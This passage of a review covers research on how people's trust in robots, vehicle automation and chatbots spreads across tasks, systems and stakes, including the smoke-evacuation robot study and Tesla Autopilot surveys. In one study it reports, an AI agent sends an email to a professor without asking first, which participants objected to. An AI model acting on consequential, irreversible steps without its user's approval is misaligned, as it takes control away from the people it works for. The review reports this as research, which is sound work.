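In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested whether people carry more trust between tasks that seem related. The study used 32 people, a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. The robot picked up objects or moved around a room, and the car parked or drove through traffic. Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted it to do other tasks.

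After participants watched the household robot do a task, their trust ratings for another task of the same type differed from their ratings for the watched task by 0.28 points on average. For a task of a different type, the average difference was 1.78 points. Seeing the robot fail to grasp a cup, for example, affected trust in its ability to pick up a can more than trust in its ability to reach the door, though it affected both.

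The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. After watching the car succeed, people readily trusted it with easier tasks but were more doubtful about harder ones. After watching it fail, they seemed to become more doubtful about harder tasks than about easier ones, but that result was not statistically reliable. If this pattern holds for chatbots, it would help the woman, who probably sees a dosage question as harder than a film question. Her chatbot's correct answers about films would do little to make her trust it on medicine, while its errors about films would make her more careful. She would still be judging difficulty by human standards, which Dreyfuss and Raux found can mislead people about AI.

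Soh and colleagues built mathematical models of this pattern. One of them places tasks in an imaginary space, with those that people see as similar close together. The influence of one task on another, as a share of its influence on itself, is

*e*^(−*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between them. At a distance of 0, a failure has its full effect. At a distance of 1, it has 37% of that effect, and at a distance of 2 only about 2%. This model and two related ones predicted people's trust in new tasks better than earlier models that gave each person a single level of trust in the machine.

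People's general opinion of the robot still correlated with their trust in it on particular tasks. The correlation was above 0.9 for tasks of the same type and difficulty as the ones they had watched, and 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different type. People seem to have both an overall opinion and more specific ones, so a researcher who measures only one could easily exaggerate or miss the carry-over between tasks. However, the study was small, and participants only rated their trust after two demonstrations of harmless tasks, with nothing to lose if they were wrong.

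### When one gauge fails

Research on older kinds of automation often found that trust spread much more readily from one part of a system to another. Researchers in this field distinguish two reactions when one part fails. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez (2022) describes users who lose trust only in the failed part as having component-specific trust, and users who also lose trust in the other parts as having system-wide trust.

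In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people on a simulated drone flight watched two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form a single impression from their experience of both. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the fuller version of this work that Keller and Rice published in 2010, with aids that were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid again lowered trust in a reliable one.

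With only two gauges, one faulty aid makes up half the system, so it might affect people's view of the whole. Later experiments therefore used four gauges and then eight, and trust still fell across the system when only one aid was unreliable. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than missed problems did.

Rice and colleagues then tested the idea on ordinary travellers, asking 94 people to imagine either a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the same flight without the fault. Those who imagined the fault gave lower ratings to other equipment on the plane, including the autopilot, the landing gear and the seat's video screen. Another 120 people imagined a rental car, and a faulty fuel warning light lowered their trust in other systems such as the cruise control and the antilock brakes. People who said they felt most negative when automated devices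 fail lost the most trust. Age, income and experience with automation did not predict the loss of trust.

These two studies only show what people say about an imagined situation, and asking someone to rate the brakes just after mentioning a fault may suggest that the brakes are suspect. The reaction may also be reasonable, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect other things, and the traveller knows nothing else about the plane. The gauge experiments are stronger evidence of overgeneralizing, because participants could watch each aid perform.

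Lopez points out that most of this research involved industrial or military systems, so it may not apply to consumer products. A chatbot could encourage system-wide trust even more than a panel of gauges does, because the gauges are visibly separate, while a chatbot answers questions about films and medicine in the same window and the same tone. But films and medicine are much less alike than two gauges on a drone, and Soh and colleagues' results suggest that this should limit how much trust carries over from one to the other.

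### Good at one crop, bad at the other

People have less reason to carry trust from one task to another when they have seen an AI perform both. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether people still do so. This would violate choice independence, the principle that someone's decision to use an AI for one task shouldn't depend on how it performs at an unrelated one.

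In the experiment, 611 participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, the researchers told participants to look mainly at wind and ignore temperature. For the hard crop, participants had to work out the rule themselves. They studied 20 example rounds showing the AI's predictions for both crops, then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In the final ten rounds, they chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's for each crop, and they earned more money for more accurate predictions.

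For some participants the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others it was just as good at one crop but made large errors on the other. The researchers also varied the weather's random effect on the crops, which was either small and constant or rare and large. The table shows how often participants used the AI for the crop it was good at.

| Crop the AI predicts well | Random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI bad at the other crop |
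|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Large, rare | 71% | 82% |

The AI's errors on the hard crop made people use it about 11 percentage points less for the easy crop, where its predictions were as accurate as before. In the version with large, rare variation, people used it less even though their estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop hadn't clearly changed.

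By contrast, errors on the easy crop did not clearly change how often people in one version used the AI for the hard crop, where they needed it most. In the other version, these errors increased that use from 71% to 82%. People who saw the errors still rated the AI as less reliable and less trustworthy overall than people with the uniformly good AI did.

One likely reason is how well people could predict without the AI. On the easy crop, they had a rule to follow and their own predictions were fairly good, so they seemed to lose little by giving up the AI. On the hard crop, 25% had no confidence in their own predictions, compared with 5% on the easy one. People with no good alternative may keep using a system they have come to distrust. If so, a lower opinion of a chatbot could affect people's behaviour least on the subjects they know least about, which include most of the medical and legal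 questions they ask.

Erlei and colleagues' participants were right to keep using the AI on the hard crop because they had seen it do well there, whereas the woman hasn't seen how well her chatbot answers dosage questions. The two crops were also much more alike than films and medicine, so participants may have formed a single judgment of how well the AI predicts irrigation. They became "experts" on the easy crop only because the researchers had given them a hint, and a doctor or a lawyer might react differently to errors in their own field.

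### Do people forget errors outside their own field?

The novelist Michael Crichton described a newspaper reader who finds an article on his own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes an article on a subject he doesn't know. Crichton called this "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. The same could happen with chatbots. A lawyer might catch an invented court case in a chatbot's answer, then accept what it tells her about her blood pressure tablets.

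This idea should count as a hypothesis about AI users, and it combines at least three possible explanations for the lawyer's behaviour. She might have forgotten the error by the afternoon. She might remember it but think it irrelevant to medicine. Such task-specific trust is sometimes correct. Or she might trust the chatbot less on medicine too, but accept its answer because she has nobody else to ask.

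Erlei and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because some of their participants saw the AI make errors on a crop they understood and then decided whether to use it on one they didn't. The errors did not clearly reduce their use of the AI on the unfamiliar crop, which looks like Gell-Mann amnesia. But these participants rated the AI lower overall, so they hadn't forgotten the errors. The third explanation may fit them better, with the important difference that they had good evidence for using the AI on the unfamiliar crop.

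Other results suggest that people don't generally forget errors when they change tasks. Participants in the betting game lost trust in a second type of question, and those who watched gauges lost trust in other aids. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the grammar task still had some effect after participants moved on to travel or pictures. However, the second task in all of these studies came at the same time as the first or within minutes of it, so the results can rule out immediate forgetting but not forgetting over hours or days.

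A direct test would have people catch AI errors in their own profession, wait a few days, and then decide whether to accept AI answers on a subject they don't know. Researchers would first remind half of them of the errors. If the reminder made people more careful, they had probably forgotten the errors. If it made no difference, they either saw the errors as irrelevant to the new subject or had no better option than accepting the answers. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by asking people how much they trust the answers and giving them an easy way to check.

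### Does one AI's mistake count against the others?

The woman might also ask a different chatbot about the medicine, such as one on her pharmacy's website. People appear to trust one AI system less after another fails. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about AI in public services such as paying unemployment benefits. People were more likely to expect an algorithm to fail after learning that another algorithm had failed than to expect a human official to fail after learning that another official had failed.

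Longoni and colleagues attribute this to how people see groups. We tend to see members of our own group as individuals and members of other groups as much alike. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far human and algorithmic decision-makers belonged to the same group as themselves, from 1 to 7. Humans averaged 5.3 and algorithms 1.9. If people see all algorithms as alike, they will take a fault in one as a sign that the others have it too.

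Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, found the same difference between AI and human errors in four experiments in different settings. They give another explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. Participants in the original research on algorithm aversion held a similar belief about statistical models. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people think that all AI systems are alike, evidence of how much the systems differ should limit the carry-over. If people think AI can't learn, evidence that a later version has corrected the error should limit it more.

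Both sets of studies compare reactions to AI with reactions to people. They show that distrust spreads further between AI systems than between people, but not that it spreads further than is justified. Longoni and colleagues note that government algorithms come from many suppliers and are unlikely to be very similar. Chatbots have more in common, since many run on the same few models. Even so, the leading models of late 2026 differed greatly in how often they guessed when they lacked the answer. A wrong film credit from one chatbot is some reason to doubt another, but a weak one if the two run on different models.

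Biswas and colleagues cite similar findings by other teams. In one study, a badly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In another, people who saw one AI behave harmfully judged AI systems in general more harshly. They generalized less when a human behaved harmfully.

Ordinary use may have a smaller effect than news of a failure. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. Only some of them had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Those who did became less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more, but also became more critical and realistic about what it could do. Their hopes for what AI could do for society and their fears about its more abstract or speculative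 uses did not change.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of talking to a chatbot, without arranging for it to make a mistake. They also measured feelings such as hope and fear rather than expected accuracy, so their result need not contradict the others. A pleasant conversation could easily leave someone's view of AI in general unchanged, even if a story about an algorithm wrongly refusing a benefit makes her suspicious of the next algorithm.

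The one exception to the limited carry-over concerns medical decisions like the woman's. People who had chatted with the chatbot became less afraid of AI in medicine, even though that first conversation had shown them more clearly what the chatbot couldn't do.

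## Does the lesson survive when the stakes rise?

Even if the film mistake has left the woman slightly less sure of her chatbot on every subject, including medicine, she still has to act on that doubt in the middle of the night while looking after a sick child. The most direct test of whether people act on such doubt in an emergency used a robot, artificial smoke and a fire alarm.

### Following a faulty robot

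Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and had it guide half of them badly. A hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and around in a circle twice before it reached the right room (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

Participants then shut the door, completed a survey and read an article while the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs in the other direction marked the doorway they had come in by. All 26 people followed the robot, including those it had guided badly earlier, whom the researchers had expected to ignore it.

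The earlier steps should have been easy here. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that most participants had recognized the robot's early mistake. Finding a meeting room and finding an exit are nearly the same task, so participants had to generalize much less than they would from films to medicine. They also had a good alternative, since they had walked in through the other door minutes before.

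Only 13 people saw the bad guidance, so the true share who would refuse to follow after seeing it could be as high as about 21%. But the experiment rules out a large effect in that setting. If half of people would refuse after seeing the mistake, the chance of all 13 following would have been about one in 8,000. Even if only 30% would refuse, it would have been about 1%.

The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For several, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it made obvious errors during the emergency, such as pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. People questioned the robot only when it made errors during the emergency, and even then some headed for the dark room.

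Wagner and colleagues count 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail as having "followed or stood by" it. That figure somewhat overstates how many relied on the robot, because it includes people who only stood beside it in the smoky hallway. Still, people seem to have given more weight to an error in front of them than to one from a few minutes earlier. Likewise, an absurd dose might alarm the woman even if the film mistake doesn't.

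### Why did they follow it?

The Georgia Tech researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure, whom people are more likely to trust under time pressure. It had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which would encourage people to see it that way. But the researchers didn't test an unmarked robot or give anyone unlimited time, so the experiment can't show how much the label or the time pressure mattered.

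Participants may also have believed that the fire was staged. Some told the researchers they thought the danger was part of the experiment. Others said they saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, add that some people in experiments like this one follow a robot because they have agreed to take part. Those people are trusting the researchers more than the robot. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who found the emergency realistic followed the robot too.

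Wagner and colleagues suggest another possibility, that many participants never made a choice. Many didn't notice the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from having followed it. If they saw only one way to go, the robot's record couldn't have affected which way they went.

People also defer to robots when there is no alarm. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by another team in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. The robot hadn't made any mistakes, and people may have found it awkward to refuse. But the study shows that someone can recognize a serious risk and still do what a robot asks.

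### The same choice on a screen

Before the smoke experiment, the Georgia Tech team tried a similar scenario on a computer. A robot got lost on the way to a meeting room and then offered to lead people out of an emergency. Its earlier mistake made many of them unwilling to follow it.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two other online experiments in more detail. Participants chose whether to take a robot guide through a maze, then chose again for a different maze. In one experiment, a quick exit earned them a bonus of up to $1. In the other, they had to imagine an emergency in which they would survive only if they got out in time. The robot led some people straight to the exit, while for others it took a roundabout route or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The table covers the 90 people in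 each experiment who took the robot into the first maze, and shows how many took it into the second.

| What was at stake | Used the robot again after good guidance | Used the robot again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Simulated survival | 97% | 50% |

Bad guidance clearly reduced use of the robot in the survival version, but the gap in the bonus version could be due to chance. Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance in both versions. So when only money was at stake, many people kept using a robot that they said they didn't trust. Some said it was better than no help, and others said they expected it to do better next time.

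The reliance threshold was about the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain why people were more careful in the survival version. The researchers told participants in the bonus version that people typically earned $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents without a robot. Taking the robot therefore gained them 50 cents if it was good and lost them 50 cents if it was bad, so it was worthwhile if they thought it more than 50% likely to be good. In the survival version, people typically survived with a good robot and died with a bad one, and about half survived without one. The threshold was again roughly 50%, because the higher stakes increased the possible gain and loss about equally.

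People probably took the decision more seriously when they imagined that their lives depended on it. Before seeing the robot perform, 70% chose to use it in the survival version, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. But the two versions were separate experiments, and the emergency robot had moving arms and emergency signs, so the stakes weren't the only difference.

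Bad guidance affected whether people relied on the robot in the online mazes but not in the smoky hallway. The online participants had to decide whether to use the robot before they entered each maze, and the researchers had told them how people fared without it. Participants in the hallway got no such prompt, and they had to decide with an alarm sounding and a robot already pointing the way. Any of these differences could explain the result, as could the belief that no university would let its volunteers come to harm. People do face real emergencies after seeing errors, such as tornadoes after false alarms, but researchers can't randomly assign who experiences them.

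### Small errors and severe ones

In both the smoke and maze experiments, the robot's earlier errors closely resembled the error people had to fear in the emergency. Everyday chatbot errors are usually more trivial and less obviously relevant. *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2017) tested errors more like these by asking people to imagine living with a home robot called Jace in an interactive on-screen story.

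Jace did ten household tasks. It did them all correctly for one group, and got the first three and the last three wrong for the others. The errors in each set of three were either all small, such as bringing an orange instead of coffee, or all severe, such as putting a phone in the toaster. The kitchen then caught fire. Participants could leave the fire to Jace, deal with it themselves, deal with it together with Jace, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade.

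The researchers had earlier asked 50 people to rate the seriousness of 20 possible errors from 1 to 7. The phone in the toaster scored 6.2 on average, and handing over the wrong jigsaw piece scored 2.6. Bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of a painkiller scored 5.3, slightly less than failing to remind someone of a job interview (5.6). Perhaps people thought they would notice the tablet before swallowing it.

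Among the 154 participants who passed the attention checks, Jace's record affected what they chose to do about the fire. After a flawless record, people were more willing than average to leave the fire to Jace and less likely to reject its help. After six severe errors, they were more likely than average to reject its help. After six small errors, they rejected its help at about the average rate for the experiment, and the most common choice was to tackle the fire together. So people trusted Jace somewhat less after small errors than after a perfect record, but they didn't turn against it. Choosing to work with the robot looks more like caution than contempt, although it was also the most common choice after a flawless record.

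Here, unlike in the smoke experiment, errors before the emergency influenced people's decisions during it. But participants had four options in front of them and no real fire to deal with, so they could easily remember what Jace had done and think about whether it mattered. They were also saying what they would do, and people don't always know how they would behave in a fire.

Rossi and colleagues later tried a more realistic version, described in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, in which six people spent time with a robot in a real house twice a week for three weeks. The robot revealed private information to a visitor and appeared to leave the gas on. Three people saw these errors on the first day and three on the last. On the last day, a red light and a siren signalled a fire in the garage.

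None of the three people who saw the errors on the first day wanted the robot's help with the fire. Of the three who saw them on the last day, two were willing to leave the fire to the robot and one wanted to tackle it together. One of the people who trusted the robot then rushed towards the exit. The result suggests that a bad first impression can last for weeks, while people who have come to like a robot may forgive it for leaving the gas on. But with groups this small, a complete split like this would arise by chance one time in ten.

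### One mistake in fourteen

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) compared mild and severe AI errors in two settings with different stakes. The 364 participants imagined either looking for military security risks or protecting children from harmful images on social media. They watched an AI classify 14 images, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The AI either got everything right or wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. That error was either mild or severe, and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

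Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups with severe errors and 3.27 in those with mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another, who saw the AI fail on its first image, changed their mind once it got the rest right.

In the military setting, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social-media setting, it lowered trust by 0.55 points, which could be due to chance. Freel and colleagues conclude that higher stakes make people less forgiving. But trust fell in both settings, and the main analysis found no significant effect of the setting, alone or combined with the severity and timing of the error. With only about 23 people in each group, the study doesn't show that the military setting caused the larger fall.

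In the military setting, a mild error did not seem to lower people's ratings of the AI. People who saw one on the last image rated the AI between 0.06 and 0.10 points higher than those who saw no errors, a difference too small to be meaningful. The film mistake the woman saw was also mild, and she has probably had plenty of right answers since. On this evidence, the mistake may have left her with little distrust for higher stakes to change.

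Freel and colleagues also found that severe errors damaged trust most when they came at the end, whereas the six people in the robot house seemed to react more strongly to errors at the beginning. The experiments are too different to settle whether early or late errors matter more. Freel's lasted about 14 minutes and measured trust right after the last error, while the robot house study gave people three weeks to recover from a bad start or build up goodwill.

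### Three effects of stakes

Researchers often say a study tests high stakes without specifying which effect of stakes they mean. Three effects matter here, and they can counteract each other.

When a wrong answer would do more harm but a right one would bring no more benefit, the reliance threshold rises, so people may reject more answers without trusting the AI any less. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study declined to answer more often when errors carried a penalty, possibly for this reason. Vafa and colleagues raised the threshold only in their calculations.

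Higher stakes also make checking more worthwhile. Someone who looks up a dose the AI suggested may find it correct and use it, so she can be more careful without rejecting more of the AI's advice.

Stress, hurry and unfamiliarity can instead push people to defer. Someone in a smoky building may follow the first clear instruction without considering another exit. High-stakes situations often involve all three, because people have little practice with fires, lawsuits or serious illness.

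Suppose everyday errors have lowered the woman's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on doses, *p*, from 97% to 93%. If she can't check an answer, she should act on it as long as the loss from a wrong answer is less than *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain from a right one. That limit is about 32 times the gain at 97% and 13 times at 93%. The lower estimate therefore changes what she should do only if the loss is between about 13 and 32 times the gain.

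If she can check, the lesson affects her decision only at much lower stakes. Suppose the trouble of reading the packet is equivalent to a tenth of the gain. She should then check whenever the loss is greater than *C*/(1 − *p*), which is 3.3 times the gain when *p* is 97% and 1.4 times when it is 93%. Once the loss is more than about three times the gain, she should read the packet whether or not she learned anything from the chatbot's mistakes. For a child's medicine, she only needs to know that AI can be wrong and that a wrong dose could do serious harm.

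That is encouraging only if she thinks to check. People in the smoky hallway could easily have checked the robot's advice against the exit signs, but many didn't notice the signs. A user who always reads the packet would be safer than one who knows the chatbot's error rate very accurately but forgets it in a crisis.

### Stakes or loss of control?

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen asked 20 computer science students to give five tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can search files and send emails by itself. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent, whether they wanted it to ask before acting, and whether they felt they needed to check the result.

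| Task | Intended stakes | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Email a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Choose and check files for submission | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Stakes alone did not determine trust. Students trusted the agent least with the email, and about as much with the submission as with the low-stakes tasks, even though an error in the submission could have meant handing in the wrong version of a graded assignment. The need to check didn't differ clearly between tasks.

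Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students minded the email most because it reached another person and they couldn't take it back. Every student complained that the agent had sent it without asking. For the submission, the agent only picked the file, and the students could look at it before handing it in.

The tasks also differed in other ways, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge. The students rated the email less successful than the submission check (3.7 compared with 4.8), so they may have trusted the agent less with the email partly because it did a worse job. The documents were invented and the email account was a test account, so nobody risked a real grade. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the study shows how people's trust varies between tasks but not whether an earlier mistake makes them more careful.

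At the end, the students tended to agree that the agent was more suitable for low-stakes tasks than for high-stakes ones (4.05 out of 5). Yet their ratings for the submission task barely reflected this view. They may have applied it only when asked about stakes.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (September 2026) studied whether people judge an error more harshly in a more serious setting, but the errors came from human experts. In the study, 166 people imagined being patients and watched a technician scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. The technician either did the scan properly or made a mistake and then corrected it, using reference material or help from an AI. The researchers compared the results with an earlier study of 157 people on academic advising.

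Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the expert in both settings, by amounts that didn't differ systematically. Trust in the AI changed little, which is reasonable because the AI hadn't made the mistake. However, the settings differed in more than their stakes, because participants watched videos of the scan but took part in an interactive advising session. The scan also always ended well, and people might have lost more trust in the technician if the mistake had harmed the patient.

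### Could people check?

The studies gave people very different ways to respond, which helps to explain why their results disagree.

| Study | What people could do | Could they check first? |
|---|---|---|
| Robinette, Li and colleagues, smoke experiment | Follow the robot or find their own way out | Yes, by looking for exit signs, but many didn't notice them |
| Robinette, Howard and Wagner, mazes | Take the robot or go alone | No |
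| Rossi and colleagues, home-robot story | Choose who should deal with the fire | Partly, by working alongside the robot |
| Freel and colleagues, image classifier | Rate their trust | They could see the images, but had no decision to make |
| Pochampally and colleagues, AI agent | Delegate tasks and rate the agent | Yes for the submission, but not for the email |
| Kim and colleagues, scan | Rate the technician and the AI | No |

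If participants only rate their trust in an AI, researchers can't tell whether those with lower trust would check its work, refuse to use it or carry on as before. Several participants in Freel and colleagues' study said they would use the AI only if a human reviewed its decisions. Despite their low ratings, they might therefore have kept using it and checked it more carefully.

Trust ratings can also exaggerate how much behaviour changes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured their reliance afterwards. In that study, reliance fell less than reported trust did. In another, which varied risk instead of errors, higher risk affected reported trust more than reliance. Six studies are too few to establish a general rule,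 but the bonus mazes showed the same pattern.

None of these experiments matched the woman's situation exactly. Her AI has made small mistakes on other subjects, her decision could hurt someone, and she has a reliable way to check within reach. In the smoke experiment, which came closest, people could have checked against an exit sign, but many didn't see it. She is more likely to notice the packet, because she has to pick it up to get the medicine out.

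## What happens to trust over months and years of use?

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than an hour, but the woman may have used her chatbot for a year or more before her son falls ill. By then she will have seen hundreds of answers, most of them probably right.

The easiest way to study long-term use is to compare heavy and light users at a single point in time. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 people, mostly students, found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT significantly more than infrequent ones. Use may build trust, but people who already trust a chatbot also have more reason to use it, and those who lost trust early may have stopped. A survey could therefore find this pattern even if use hadn't increased anyone's trust.

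Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. They have done this for longer with drivers than with chatbot users.

### Warnings that drivers forget

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle some situations, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Matthias Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports two studies of how new users' knowledge of those situations changes with experience.

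In the first, which Beggiato and Krems published in 2013, 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The cruise control worked identically for everyone, but one group read a correct description of it, another read one that left out its problems, and the third read one that included problems that never occurred.

Trust grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same problems as everyone else. Trust started lower among those who had read the extra warnings, but it also grew. Among drivers who had read the idealized description, trust kept falling. The failures lowered trust only when drivers weren't expecting them, much as an ideal reasoner would revise her estimate more after a surprising error than an expected one.

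Drivers in the third group gradually forgot the problems they had been warned about that never occurred, and stopped watching for them. Because drivers who expect trouble should spend less time on other tasks, Beggiato gave everyone a visual side task during the drives. By the second drive, the warnings about those problems already affected drivers' attention less.

Those warnings were false, so the drivers in the simulator were right to drop them. The second study in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, shows that drivers can also forget true ones. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove a real car with it ten times on the same route over two months. Their trust rose quickly and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. But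 they tended to forget the limitations they had read about and never encountered.

A driver can't tell a problem that will never happen from one that hasn't happened yet, so experience weakens true warnings as well as false ones. If the woman once read that chatbots make mistakes about both films and medicine, but has caught only mistakes about films, she could easily remember the warning about films and forget the one about medicine. The driving study was small and used a single route, so people may forget warnings about chatbots much faster or slower.

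### Six months with a new car

*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) pointed out that many studies of adaptive cruise control tested only people who had never used it. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) instead followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with the system. Over about six months, 37 of them answered the same true-or-false questions six times. The questions covered what the system does and its limitations, such as whether it might fail to detect a stopped vehicle ahead. The drivers also rated their confidence in each answer.

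| Week | Right answers about functions | Right answers about limitations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The drivers' confidence rose by 14 points, far more than chance would explain, while their overall knowledge rose by only 6 points, which could be due to chance. They seem to have learned most of what they did learn about limitations in the first month, but their confidence kept rising for another five. The confidence score is an average rating on a four-point scale, converted to a percentage, so 84% confidence does not mean that drivers expected 84% of their answers to be right.

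After six months of daily opportunities to learn, 12 of the 37 drivers were confident but poorly informed. On average, they answered 67% of questions correctly and had a confidence score of 90%. Their confidence had risen by 18.5 points over the six months, while their knowledge had fallen slightly. Carney and colleagues chose this group by its final scores, which makes a lack of improvement more likely to appear.

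At the end of the study, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator and met situations that the cruise control couldn't handle, such as a slow motorcycle. Their knowledge scores did not predict how fast they reacted. But when Carney and colleagues added drivers from an earlier study, people who knew more reacted faster. After six months of ownership, people knew more than drivers with almost no training, but less than a group that the researchers had screened and trained.

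### Tesla owners who had seen Autopilot fail

The new owners mostly learned about a system that worked, but the Tesla owners surveyed in *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dikmen and Burns, 2017) had often seen theirs go wrong. They used Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Dikmen (2017) reports the full results in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*.

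Of the 109 Autopilot users, 62% had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour. Most of these incidents involved the car losing track of its lane. Cars swerved, tried to take exit ramps, or moved across lanes, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. Even so, users' trust averaged 4.02 out of 5, compared with the 2.83 they remembered from when they started. Trust had risen both for those who had experienced an incident and for those who hadn't.

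Owners who had experienced an incident trusted Autopilot less than other owners did, but they also remembered trusting it less at the start. The incident may not have caused the difference, because drivers who are already wary may notice more odd behaviour. Alternatively, the incident may have changed how they remembered their first impressions. Owners who thought their incident was riskier used Autopilot somewhat less often, but did not clearly trust it less.

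The survey questioned people only once, so the evidence that their trust rose depends on their memories. The sample came from online forums and social media, and was 94% male and unusually enthusiastic about technology. Owners who had given up on Autopilot may have been less likely to respond.

None of the incidents had a bad outcome, which Dikmen suggests may have made them seem less risky. Almost all the drivers said they took control after an incident, and most said they turned Autopilot back on once the difficult stretch was over. Dikmen also suggests that frequent small incidents may be teaching drivers to stay alert. If so, their trust rose while they remained ready to intervene, which roughly fits the hopeful view of everyday errors. But Dikmen expects failures to become rarer and drivers to get less of this practice.

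### Following the users of AI

The studies of AI users are shorter. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Respondents rated its reliability at an average of 4.1 out of 8 in the first survey, 5.0 in the second and 4.9 in the third, while their average rating of how safe their data was fell from 5.9 to 4.9. This suggests that trust in different aspects of AI can move in opposite directions.

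The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so at least 15 people in the second survey were new, and at least 13 of its participants did not take part in the third. A rise of less than a point could come from this turnover, particularly since the share of students grew from 43% to 61%. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot and did not test whether the changes were larger than chance alone would produce.

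They also gave participants four maths problems of increasing difficulty. On the hardest, 48% of the answers were right, and people's belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by about 35 points. But only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated its answer, so the two figures may not cover the same participants. At most, the result suggests that daily use had not taught people to recognize wrong answers to hard problems.

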